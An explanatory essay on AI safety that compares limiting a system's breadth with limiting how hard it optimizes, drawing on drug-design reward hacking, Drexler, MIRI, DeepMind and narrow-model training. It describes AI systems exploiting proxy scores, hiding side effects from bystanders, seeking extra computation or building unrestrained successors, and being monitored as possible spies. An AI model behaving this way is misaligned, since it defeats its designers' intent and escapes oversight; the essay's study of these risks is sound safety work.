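# Limiting What an AI System Can Do or How Hard It Optimizes

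## Two ways to limit an AI system

Engineers can make an AI system safer by limiting what it can do or how hard it optimizes. A *breadth limit* restricts the domains in which the system is competent or the actions it may take, as with a translation program that knows no chemistry. An *intensity limit* restricts how strongly the system, or the process that trains it, selects for a high score on its objective. For example, a chess program might be allowed to examine only a thousand positions before each move.

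Limiting what a system can do is meant to prevent it from acting, or helping someone else act, in areas where nobody wanted it to. Limiting how hard it optimizes addresses the worry that a system will stay within its assigned job but do it in a way that raises its score while defeating the job's purpose.

### A drug-design service

A laboratory might give a drug-discovery service the name of a protein involved in a disease and get back a list of molecules likely to act on it. Within the service, a generator writes candidate molecules, often as strings of characters (CCO stands for ethanol). A predictor, trained on compounds that chemists have already tested, gives each candidate a predicted-efficacy score. The service then tries to get the highest score it can. It may generate a great many candidates and keep the best, or it may use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator after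 every batch so that high-scoring molecules appear more often.

One such system is REINVENT, described in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which tunes a generator with general knowledge of chemistry toward whatever property the user rewards. The paper also reports that rentosertib, a drug candidate from an AI-enabled discovery program, has reached a published Phase 2a clinical trial.

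An operator who wants to limit what the service can do can train the generator only on molecules, so that it never learns to write code or emails. The operator can also cut the service's connection to the internet and give it no account for ordering compounds from a contract laboratory, so that a chemist has to place every order. These limits don't change how hard the service optimizes for the score. It may still rate ten billion molecules and return the one that scores highest.

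To make the service optimize less, the operator can have it score ten thousand candidates instead of ten billion, or stop at the first molecule whose predicted efficacy reaches a set threshold. The operator can also end the reinforcement learning early, while the generator still writes molecules much like the ones it first learned from. These measures don't restrict the service's tools, so even with all three in place it could still hold a laboratory account and spend money through it.

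### Competence and permission

Breadth has two parts, and a system can be broad in one but narrow in the other. *Competence breadth* is the range of domains in which a model can perform well, whether or not anyone allows it to. *Action scope* is the set of tools, data and actions that a deployed system may use.

If the operator builds the drug service on a general-purpose language model and permits it only to return lists of molecules, the system's action scope is small but its competence breadth is very large. The model can still write software and persuasive arguments, and anyone who steals a copy or finds a gap in the permissions can use those abilities. If a generator trained only on molecules instead controls a robotic synthesis laboratory directly, its competence is narrow, but it can make toxic compounds.

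Training determines an AI system's competence, which developers find hard to change afterwards. Its permissions are set at deployment, and an administrator can widen or withdraw them in an afternoon. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. Drexler relies on the separation between competence and permissions when he argues that a system can keep to one task without being ignorant of everything else.

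### Why a high score can mislead

The case for limiting intensity starts with the fact that nobody can compute how well a new molecule will work in a patient. The service instead maximizes a *proxy objective*, a measurable score that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want. Drug design relies on such proxies. According to Liu and Liu, a predicted-activity score stands in for biological activity, and a docking score, which comes from simulating how the molecule fits into a pocket of the protein, stands in for binding strength. Other formulas approximate how drug-like a molecule is and how easily a chemist could make it.

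Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. For example, a good docking score is fair evidence of binding when molecules weren't chosen for their scores. But docking scores also tend to rise with the size of the molecule, so a search for the highest scores favors large molecules whether or not they bind well. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a 2025 perspective article on generative drug design, describes the typical result, in which a generator attaches long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein. The chains raise the score, but they also make the molecule harder to produce and worse at passing through membranes.

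Some simple statistics separate the mild form of the problem from the serious one. Write the score as S = V + E, where V is the true value of a molecule and E is the predictor's error, and suppose that the two are independent, bell-shaped and centred on zero. The expected true value of a molecule with score s is then

s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If value and error vary equally, half of a top molecule's lead over the average score is real and half is error. Selecting harder still helps under these assumptions because a higher score always means a higher expected value, but the gain in value is smaller than the gain in score.

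The serious form occurs when the errors are much larger in some regions than in others. A search for high scores then moves toward the regions with the largest errors. A predictor trained on known compounds is least reliable on molecules unlike them, and a generator can invent such molecules. Beyond some point, true efficacy may fall while the score keeps rising. *Overoptimization* means optimizing a proxy past that point.

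Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, ran the comparison on EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. Their generator maximized three predictions together: activity against EGFR, metabolic stability and membrane permeability. In one version, any molecule too unlike the predictors' training data received a reward of zero. The program tuned the required similarity for each predictor and settled on 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The high-scoring molecules from this version contained quinazoline, a structure characteristic of known EGFR inhibitors. Without the requirement, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules were far from any known inhibitor. Resemblance to known inhibitors is only indirect evidence that a molecule works, since an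 unfamiliar one might work too. But the lack of resemblance does show that the second search had reached molecules for which nobody had grounds to trust the predictions.

A similarity requirement limits intensity rather than breadth, even though it rules some molecules out. The service keeps its domain and its tools, but it can no longer follow the score far from a reference set. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a reference set, use a related idea.

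### Where the selection happens

Selection for a high score can take place during training or while the system is running. In training, each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and over thousands of updates the generator itself changes. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes this process in materials design, where the reward rose with a crystal's predicted stability relative to known compounds. In a run without one of the safeguards, the generator moved toward crystals of a single element, for which the reference data were sparse and the reward was easy to inflate. The share of outputs scored against sparse references rose from 0.19 to 0.58 over the run. The researchers closed this loophole with a fixed penalty for every single-element crystal. Selection can also improve outputs, and one version of the reward raised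 the share of crystals that passed a benchmark of stability and novelty from 13.4% to 39.3%.

*PairIT* (2026), a system that improves on a given starting molecule, shows how much one restraint can matter. When its developers removed the penalty for straying from the starting molecule, training collapsed onto molecules that exploited errors in the property model. The share of outputs that were valid, new and improved dropped to 0% on a task about crossing the blood–brain barrier and to 22% on one about HIV. With the penalty restored, the outputs again resembled their starting molecules and predicted activity stayed high.

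Search at run time doesn't change the generator or the predictor. The operator applies more selection by scoring more candidates or by accepting only those nearer the top of the ranking, and these choices can have opposite effects. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, compared docking campaigns against AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. The share of tested molecules that worked rose from 2% with a library of 99 million candidates to 25% with 1.7 billion and 37% with 13.2 billion. But in earlier campaigns on three proteins, the best cut-off was near the top 1 in 100,000, and in the team's experience artifacts begin to appear beyond the top 1 in a million. For the largest library, those cut-offs leave 132,000 and 13,200 molecules, so a chemist who tested only the ten highest scorers would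 be choosing from the range where artifacts are most likely. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, a 2024 review, adds that the chance of encountering such artifacts grows with the size of the library.

Liu and Liu consider the damage from a flawed score "relatively contained" when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, and greater when the same score guides the generation of new ones. Ranking can only promote overrated molecules that are already on the list, whereas training can teach the generator to produce more of them.

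Computation is a rough measure of selection both in training and in searching among candidates, because every training update and every scored candidate takes machine time, but it can badly misstate the amount. ChemSTEP, a method introduced by Mailhot and colleagues, docks a sample of molecules, looks for others similar to the best ones, docks those, and repeats. It had found 80% of 241 high-ranking compounds after docking 0.5% of the library, so cutting the number of docking runs by a factor of two hundred would have removed rather little of the selection. Extra computation can also go toward a better proxy instead of a harder search. Detailed simulations of binding energy take far more computation than docking and, in suitable cases, give better estimates.

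### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay Keep the Future Human sorts AI systems by three properties rather than two limits. It defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high levels of all three. He recommends building powerful tools that avoid this combination and setting hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI.

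The table classifies some familiar systems, and the drug service, under both schemes. The self-driving car is hypothetical and outperforms every human driver.

| System | High in | Competence breadth | Action scope | Intensity of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Intelligence | One scientific problem | Returns a structure | Strong in training, slight at run time |
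| Robotic lawn mower | Autonomy | One chore | Drives and cuts inside a boundary | Slight |
| Self-driving car | Autonomy, intelligence | Driving | Controls a vehicle on public roads | Strong in training, continuous planning at run time |
| Drug-design service | Intelligence | Molecules | Returns a list | Whatever the operator sets |
| General-purpose agent | All three | Most work done on a computer | Files, websites, code, other programs | Strong in training, often strong at run time |

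Generality corresponds closely to competence breadth. Autonomy is related to action scope, but it describes how long a system acts without a person's approval, while action scope describes what the system may do at all. The lawn mower works alone all afternoon, though its action scope is very narrow. A drug service that may order any chemical on the market, provided a chemist signs each order, has a wide action scope and little autonomy. An operator can therefore reduce autonomy by requiring more approvals, without removing any tools.

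Intelligence and intensity are less closely related. A docking program that evaluates 13 billion molecules one by one applies enormous selection with no knowledge of chemistry beyond its scoring formula. A very capable model that gives one quick answer applies hardly any selection at run time, although its training applied a great deal. Reducing training therefore usually reduces both intelligence and intensity, while shortening the search at run time doesn't change what the model has learned.

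Aguirre's three properties also have little to do with whether the score is any good. The drug service has low autonomy and low generality, so it is well outside the intersection he warns about, but it can still return a list of worthless molecules by optimizing a poor proxy too hard. This omission matters less for his purposes, since his scheme deals mainly with loss of control and the replacement of people.

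### Four questions for comparing the limits

A limit should be judged first by which failures it prevents. Taking away the laboratory account stops the service from having a bad molecule made on its own initiative, but doesn't improve the list of molecules. Ending the reinforcement learning early may well improve the list, though it offers no protection against a customer who wants a poison.

Both kinds of limit can make a system less useful. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, docked libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against the same receptor. About 17% of the tested molecules bound in each case, but the best from the larger library bound at least 14 times more strongly than the best from the smaller one. The researchers caution that the smaller campaign, with only 34 molecules tested, was underpowered.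 If the difference is real, an operator who searches less gives up some of the strongest candidates. With breadth limits, the service can no longer take on some jobs, and chemists spend hours placing orders by hand.

Some limits are easier for an outsider to verify than others. An auditor can check whether the service holds credentials for a laboratory. Proving that a model lacks some competence is harder, because a failed test may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly. A good-enough threshold may be a single line of code, which the operator can change after the audit.

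The limit also has to survive competition. A company that scores ten thousand molecules has to compete with one that scores ten billion. If the limit mostly removes artifacts, customers may prefer the restrained service, and the limit would then last without a law requiring it. If it also removes the best drugs, the company and every rival that adopted the same rule will be under pressure to lift it.

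## Why some researchers would limit breadth and others intensity

Researchers who favor different limits disagree about what strong optimization does to an AI system. Drexler, who wrote his 2019 report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that it can make a system narrower and therefore safer. If he is right, developers can optimize a system very strongly if they hold it to a well-defined task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a system that optimizes hard will find the flaws in whatever goal its designers wrote down. On this view, even a well-defined task can go badly wrong when a capable system pursues it to the limit.

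### Drexler's argument for bounded tasks

Writers on AI risk have often assumed that stronger optimization widens the range of things a system can do. Drexler replies that they usually have open-ended goals in mind, with few limits on resources. He expects the opposite when a system provides a service with a bounded job. His argument has four steps:

1. Developers give the service an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope.
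2. They count the resources it uses, and its effects outside the task, as costs.
3. Abilities that don't help with the task take up memory and computation, so a development process that minimizes cost leaves them out.
4. The more strongly developers optimize such a system, the narrower its abilities and behavior become.

Drexler compares AI systems to vehicles. Engineers who design a vehicle for one purpose give up others, so a race car has no room for a busload of people and a bus won't break a speed record. He argues that an efficient translation program will likewise never plan a route for a car.

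He also expects cost pressure to make devious plans less likely. To use an unexpected mechanism in a plan, the system must model that mechanism, and an efficient system would lack the information or spare computation to do so. Developers could strengthen the effect by setting the cost of computation in the objective above its market price.

Developers can limit and monitor what an AI system does without understanding the inside of a neural network. They control what information goes into the system, and it can infer only so much beyond that. Nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone, for instance. A component can't pass on information it never received, however obscure the code it uses to exchange messages with other components. Drexler expects that a component trained with access to an efficient outside tool, such as a physics simulator, won't develop a duplicate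 of the tool internally, so people can watch when it calls the tool. In a system that organizes food production, calls to a delivery service would be normal, but calls to a neurotoxin synthesis service might set off a warning.

### A bounded goal can still invite unlimited effort

Relying on a bounded objective is a problem because a system can put unbounded effort into achieving it. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," which is ordered to fill a cauldron and keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

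Suppose that a program controls the broomstick and receives a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron and ends at a fixed time, and no outcome can score above 1. But a program that maximizes expected utility is then maximizing a probability:

expected utility = P(cauldron at least 90% full by 1 p.m.)

This probability never reaches exactly 1, because the camera might be faulty or the program's memory might hold a wrong reading. Another bucket of water always makes success slightly more likely, so the program always has a reason to pour one.

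Drexler's second step could stop it. Suppose that the cauldron looks full, that the chance of error is 1%, and that each extra bucket cuts this chance to a tenth. The next bucket then adds 0.009 to expected utility, the one after it 0.0009, and later ones even less. Without a penalty, every extra bucket is worth pouring. If the objective subtracts 0.001 for each bucket, the program pours one more and stops.

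So a boundary in space and time isn't enough by itself, but adding a penalty for effort can make it enough. Arbital suggests another fix, which is to let the program accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The program then has no reason to keep adding buckets, but it could still accept a plan that floods the workshop. Either fix has to apply to every part of the system. If one internal process still tries to optimize its memory use as far as possible, the system can expend unlimited effort.

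### Costs that nobody thought to include

Penalizing the program for using buckets prevents a flood only if buckets are its only way to get water. If it can also open a water main, it can avoid the penalty by doing so, which makes flooding more attractive than careful pouring. The designers would also need to include the wet floor in the objective, along with anything else the program might damage.

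*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes a general form of this warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the world's variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any change in a variable the objective leaves out. If people care about one of those omitted variables, the result may be very bad. Stronger optimization then makes the result worse, which is the reverse of Drexler's fourth step.

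Drexler's example of the chatbot XiaoIce shows how commercial objectives can leave out such costs. XiaoIce was built for supportive emotional relationships with its users, and its training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. Under that objective, an evening a user loses to the chatbot counts as a success. Drexler discusses XiaoIce as a case of the special risks that come with humanlike skills, and he doesn't claim that every AI service has harmless aims.

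Instead of listing every harm a system should avoid, designers can penalize side effects in general. Taylor and colleagues describe a version of this approach from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The designers choose features that summarize the state of the world, and the system predicts how those features will turn out if it carries out a plan and if it does nothing. The larger the difference between the two predictions, the larger the penalty.

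A penalty for changing the world also applies to useful work. If the system builds someone a house, this will change the owner's life for years, so the system might reduce its penalty by keeping the owner out. Taylor and colleagues consider exempting effects that follow causally from the finished house. This would let the owner move in, but it would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house, so the system would still need to ask people about some consequences.

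Drexler would have AI systems predict what people approve of, using news, fiction, law and other records of human reactions. He acknowledges that such a model may miss harms that nobody foresees, but he expects it to catch many misguided plans whose intended results people would reject. A participant in the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* raises a harder problem, which is that a powerful search might find a plan that would kill people but that they would mistakenly approve, so even a correct prediction of their approval would not prevent the disaster.

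An argument that relies on measuring a system's resource use and other effects is most convincing when the system has few ways to affect the world. Developers can measure a translation program's memory and computing time, and the program does little besides return text. The argument is far less convincing for a system that runs laboratories or manages a company, where nobody can list all the effects that matter.

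### Whether unneeded abilities disappear

The vehicle comparison works because seats add weight, which slows a race car down. Extra knowledge may not hinder an AI system in the same way. Drexler himself explains that a good translator needs to understand motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects, so developers who optimize a translation program will add broad knowledge to it.

Drexler therefore separates a system's task from its knowledge. A translation program turns one string of text into another, however much it knows about the world. This route to safety differs from his four steps, which give developers a system with few abilities. The translation program may have many, and its safety depends on what its training rewards and what its outputs can affect. Its competence breadth grows while its action scope stays small.

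The translation research that Drexler cites also gives some reason to doubt that unneeded abilities always make a model much larger. Google engineers trained one model to handle 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It was no larger than their model for a single pair and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. A company that wants only one of those pairs would save little memory by removing the other eleven. But these abilities are closely related, so the result doesn't show that knowledge of chemistry or persuasion would require equally few extra parameters.

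A more basic objection is that a general system may have no separate part to weaken. Engineers could leave out a module for reasoning about people if it were separate from the one for reasoning about chemistry. But a system that learns general methods of reasoning can apply the same methods to both, so weakening them would also damage the useful work. Proposals to remove a system's "drive" or "ambition" face the same difficulty, since nobody has shown that these exist as separate components.

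General-purpose language models support Drexler's claim that broad knowledge is compatible with a focused service. One model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions, and developers steer it toward a single role with instructions or a modest amount of further training. But the model usually keeps its wider abilities while it performs the narrow role, contrary to the third step of his argument. Developers do have a strong incentive to make models smaller and cheaper to run, but they also save money by training one large model and using it for thousands of tasks, which favors breadth.

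Drexler's prediction may still hold for systems that developers train for only one job from the start. A vision system trained only on images, for example, won't prove theorems. Experiments are needed to show how far developers can separate skills in a model that has already learned many of them. The section on models trained or edited for few domains covers this question.

### Selecting a design and searching for an answer

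In the last step of the argument, from strong optimization to narrow behavior, "optimization" means that developers compare designs and keep the one that does the task best for the least cost. MIRI's researchers worry mainly about a system that itself searches for the plan or output with the highest score. Developers can optimize a design a great deal without reducing the system's own search at all.

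In the drug-design service, an operator might choose the smallest generator that still produces good molecules. It would have fewer unrelated abilities, as Drexler expects, but it could still search just as hard for a high score. Similarly, the race car has fewer uses than a family car but is more dangerous on a crowded street.

If Drexler is right about how designs become narrow, the two limits can work against each other. An operator who starts with a general model and stops training it for a task early selects less strongly for a high score, but the model may keep unrelated abilities that further training under cost pressure would have removed. The operator would then need another way to limit what the model can do.

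### The case for optimizing less hard

Taylor and colleagues imagine researchers asking an advanced system for plans to cure Parkinson's disease. The researchers might welcome a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but not a plan to cover large areas with robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly and damage the biosphere. Both plans serve the assigned goal, and the second might lead to a cure sooner.

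Designers can try to write a better objective, or they can build a system that behaves tolerably even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Limits on intensity belong to the second approach. Taylor and colleagues informally define "mild optimization" as pursuing a goal without trying too hard. The system stops when it has done the job pretty well, and doesn't use more resources to reach the best possible score.

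They want this because a more capable system is better at finding loopholes. A program that learns to play a video game for points may discover a glitch that yields an enormous score, and from then on it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game. A weaker program might never have found it. The same can happen with physical products. If a system learns from 10,000 examples what a screwdriver is and then has to make screwdrivers cheaply, it may produce tiny ones that fit the learned concept and cost less but are useless to people.

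Adding conditions to the objective gives the system more things to optimize. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips that uses every resource it has to check its count and make sure its sensors aren't faulty. Another system, penalized for side effects, goes to great lengths to stop bystanders from noticing what it does. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point about an AI that has to paint one car pink with as little impact as possible. Such a system might search through very strange plans to improve the twentieth decimal place of its impact score, and any subtle flaw in its impact measure would then matter. A system that settled for fairly low impact would put much less optimization pressure on the measure.

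The other part of the case is that important work often needs breadth. Even the acceptable plan for Parkinson's disease involves renting computers and organizing a search, as well as pharmacology. *Task-directed AGI* applies this reasoning to what it calls a task-based AGI (artificial general intelligence), a broadly capable system that carries out limited orders from people. Such a system can ask its users questions before and during a job, and needs only as much power as the job requires. Describing a safe way to cure cancer may also be much easier than describing everything that people value. Even so, according to the page, this approach might only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

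Taylor and colleagues also give a reason to distrust safeguards that rely on incompetence. They want methods that still work on systems far more capable than those of 2016, and they consider a safeguard unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system's ignorance of a fact it could discover or its failure to think of a particular strategy. A drug model that can't cause harm because it has never learned about computer networks would fail this standard if it could later learn about them. The standard is less of a problem for restrictions on action scope, because a system may understand networks well and still have no connection to one.

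But intensity limits have trouble meeting the same standard. Taylor and colleagues point out that many existing systems were mild only because they lacked resources and ability. Game designers also restrict how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it, and engineers stop training early so that a model doesn't fit its training data too closely. These methods work when the designers control all the computation, but a more capable system might obtain more elsewhere or build a second system that optimizes without restraint. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had a good measure of how hard a system is optimizing, which makes it difficult to penalize a system for optimizing too hard.

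An objective that scores every satisfactory result equally doesn't solve the problem either, as the broomstick example showed. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* reports Yudkowsky's hypothesis that many proposed repairs will leave similar problems. Taylor's quantilizer is an attempt at a sounder rule, and the section on satisficing and quantilization explains what it can guarantee.

For these reasons the same writers don't rely on intensity limits alone. According to Arbital, mild optimization works best together with low impact and a small, achievable goal, since each covers failures that the others allow. Task-directed AGI also includes two designs that limit breadth. An "oracle" only answers questions, so its range of actions is small. A "behaviorist genie" may understand materials and machines extremely well, but its designers prevent it from modeling human minds in detail, which would make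 it hard for it to manipulate people. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announces the research agenda by Taylor and colleagues, lists the first three of the eight topics under the heading of increasing safety by reducing autonomy.

One participant in the discussion under *Task-directed AGI* objects to reducing autonomy because a system that takes every objective from a person will be at an enormous disadvantage. People would have to join in every medium- and long-term decision. They would need advice from other AI systems, which would need human instructions too, so the human effort could grow exponentially. This critic would let the system predict most instructions and consult a person only occasionally. The reply is that learning to predict human judgment across all situations may be much harder than building a cautious system that makes a burrito when asked and reports any large effects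 it expects. Neither side offers measurements, and the better approach probably depends on how often a job raises a question that only a person can settle.

### How later proposals combine the limits

More recent plans deal with systems that are already general and focus mainly on access and permissions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so it takes broad competence as given.

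Some researchers would ideally remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but they write that unlearning has so far "remained elusive technically" and might damage too many beneficial uses. They would therefore restrict dangerous abilities to approved users and purposes, monitor requests, and protect the model from theft. If the model itself has harmful aims, they would limit what it can access and monitor it closely, much as a computer-security team would with an employee who might be a spy. These measures mainly limit the scope of the system's actions and who may use it.

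Shah and colleagues' timetable helps explain their choice. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer safeguards that developers can add quickly to current training methods. They also expect abilities to grow without large sudden jumps as developers use more computation and research, which lets them plan for the next several increases in scale and test their methods along the way. Taylor and colleagues asked for solutions that would hold for far more capable systems, a much harder requirement that fewer methods can meet.

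Shah and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of making a system less competent. They distinguish deliberate harm from mistakes, in which a system doesn't know its actions will do damage. Their example is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. One remedy they list for such mistakes is making the system more capable. A competence limit could cause more of them if it removed knowledge that seemed irrelevant to the job. For example, a translation program would do worse if it knew nothing about sports.

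Aguirre, by contrast, calls for limits before the most general systems exist. He is concerned about the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, so he would permit systems that are strong in one or two of them, such as a broadly knowledgeable assistant that acts only with human approval. The caps he recommends on computation affect both breadth and intensity, because developers can use extra computation to cover more subjects, to select more strongly for a high score, or both. For someone who objects to only one of these uses, the caps also restrict the other.

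Alternatively, a developer could limit many abilities at once rather than three broad properties. The developer would look for a system strong enough in a few areas to provide major benefits, but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold is an existing example. The developer would also need assurance that people could interrupt the system in time, and this assurance would have to be stronger as the system's possible effects grew.

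This approach is hardest to apply where the useful ability is nearly the same as the dangerous one. A model that designs medicines has to understand toxicity, and a system that tests critical software has to recognize ways of breaking it. Developers could still restrict the system's actions and users in those areas, but they couldn't count on it not knowing how to cause harm. It is still a conjecture that enough valuable work lies outside those areas.

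### What the disagreement turns on

The choice between limiting breadth and limiting intensity depends largely on whether competence in one domain can be separated from competence in others. If developers can build a system that is excellent at chemistry but incapable of persuasion, a competence limit protects people even when a thief copies the model or an operator sets the permissions badly. Drexler has good reason to expect this separation in systems trained on only one kind of task with restricted data. Shah and colleagues report difficulty with unlearning, which suggests that the separation is much harder to achieve in a general model after training. For now, the argument for narrow competence is stronger for designing new systems than for repairing existing ones.

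Researchers also differ about how harm is most likely to occur. The broomstick does damage using only water, and a tiny screwdriver is a bad result from an ordinary factory. Removing unrelated knowledge wouldn't prevent either, although a rule limiting the broomstick to three buckets would prevent the flood. By contrast, when a customer wants a poison from the drug service, only a limit on the service's knowledge, actions or customers would help.

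Some failures involve both breadth and intensity. A system that hides its side effects from bystanders, for example, does so because it is optimizing hard to reduce a penalty. A milder search might never have found that plan, and a system with no model of human attention couldn't have carried out the deception. Yudkowsky's side better explains why such a system would look for harmful means, but Drexler's side has the more practical remedy when developers know in advance that a job doesn't require certain means.

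The remaining disagreement is about who would keep a limit in place. Drexler expects competition to do much to keep limits in place, because customers won't pay for computation that doesn't help with their task. That is plausible for a small program that runs millions of times a day, but less so for a general model whose owner profits from every additional use. Competition doesn't favor mild optimization in the same way when a harder search brings better results, so designers would have to build it in and operators would have to leave it alone. Users of a task-directed AGI can also give it new orders for as long as it runs, which Arbital warns exposes them to continuing temptation. Shah and colleagues want wider agreement on safety standards so that competitive pressure doesn't lead companies to lower their own. Aguirre wants hard caps on computation, which take the decision away from individual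 developers but require someone with the power to enforce them on every developer.

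## Models trained or edited to be competent in few domains

Drexler's case for bounded services depends on developers being able to make a system strong in one domain and weak in others. They can try training a specialist from scratch on data from a single domain, cutting a general model down to the skill they want, filtering a domain's text out of the training data, or changing a finished model so that it loses knowledge or skill in a chosen domain (*unlearning*). In experiments so far, intervening earlier in a model's development has worked better than intervening later. Teaching a model a subject it never learned usually takes more effort than restoring one that developers suppressed after training, but the effort can still be small.

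In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) name narrow knowledge as one way to make an AI agent less dangerous. They list it alongside a smaller range of actions, a shorter planning horizon and a second AI system that checks what the agent is about to do, so they don't expect it to be enough by itself.

### Training a specialist from scratch

To build a specialist model, developers train a new network only on data from one domain. This works well in some fields. A self-driving car's model doesn't need to be trained on books, and the ESM-2 models, which are trained only on protein sequences, can predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

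The method fails when a skill is too hard to learn from examples of that skill alone. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial problem. A network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros and four switches, each tied to its own four positions in the string. When one switch is on, the network has to say whether its four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. If they hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is "odd" because there are three ones. When all four switches are on, the network has to give the answer for all sixteen positions together.

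The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small problems and the sixteen-position problem. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them had learned the large problem, typically after fewer than 200 million. Of 40 networks trained on the large problem alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples. Lack of practice can't explain the failure, since the large problem made up only a fifth of the examples in the mixture.

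The large problem is hard because changing any one of the sixteen digits reverses the answer. A network that uses only fifteen of them does no better than chance, so learning part of the problem doesn't improve its accuracy. The small problems break the task into steps, and a network that can solve all four only has to combine the results. Networks with two internal layers, which can solve the small problems first and then combine the results, learned much faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 single-layer networks also learned the large problem from mixed data, so broad training must help in some other way too.

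Michaud and colleagues call their problem fairly contrived and don't know how often real tasks behave like it. Their "broad" data were also fairly narrow, since every extra problem was a component of the large one. A developer who knew the components of a useful skill could teach those and leave out everything else. Nobody has a list of the components of writing software or proving theorems, and the best systems in those fields can also answer questions about unrelated subjects, such as Roman history and home cooking.

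### Cutting down a general model

If a skill requires broad training, a developer can train a model broadly and then try to keep only the useful part. In *distillation*, a large "teacher" model processes examples from the chosen domain, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probability the teacher assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than a list of correct answers because they show which wrong answers the teacher rated as more likely.

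In *pruning*, the developer deletes parts of the general model itself. Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, an importance score:

importance = | average loss without the neuron − average loss with it |

The researchers measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, only on the task they wanted to keep. They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores, then trained the network a little more to repair the damage.

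Pruning would leave only the wanted skill if every skill had its own neurons. To test this, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of odd-or-even problems, then tried to remove the skill for one family while keeping the other. The two skills often shared neurons. Even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a short period of retraining often partly restored the unwanted one. How much the skills overlapped depended heavily on the network's random starting values.

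Ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping its skills in separate places. According to one hypothesis, networks also need to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they store each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

A penalty during training can partly separate the skills. Michaud and colleagues trained a network for another 10,000 steps on the problems they wanted to keep, while penalizing the size of each neuron's connections. This shrank the connections of unneeded neurons toward zero. They could then prune more aggressively, and retraining did not recover the unwanted skill in any of their tests.

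They also compared pruning with distillation on more realistic tasks. On recognizing handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy, pruning produced smaller networks from fewer examples. It reliably produced networks with fewer than 25 neurons, which distillation and training from scratch couldn't do. For predicting Python code, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters. At a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did better than models distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and better than networks trained from scratch. The comparison doesn't count the resources needed to train the general model.

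But a small model that is good at Python isn't necessarily bad at everything else. The researchers didn't test their digit and Python models outside the chosen task, which they list as a limitation. They also found that, after enough retraining, models that had lost neurons at random did as well as models that had lost their lowest-scoring neurons. The scores apparently hadn't identified a separate group of Python neurons, so a pruned Python model might still retain a good deal of chemistry knowledge. For now, the experiments support pruning more as a way to make models cheaper than as a way to make them safe.

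According to Michaud and colleagues, if a general model consists of many task-specific mechanisms, developers should in principle be able to move the skills they want into a small network. If the general model instead relies on one general method of reasoning, as the objection to Drexler supposed, an equally strong specialist may be very hard to build.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes most or all of the text on one subject from a model's training data but leaves the model broad. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to be competent in ordinary biology but not in subjects related to biological weapons.

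A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

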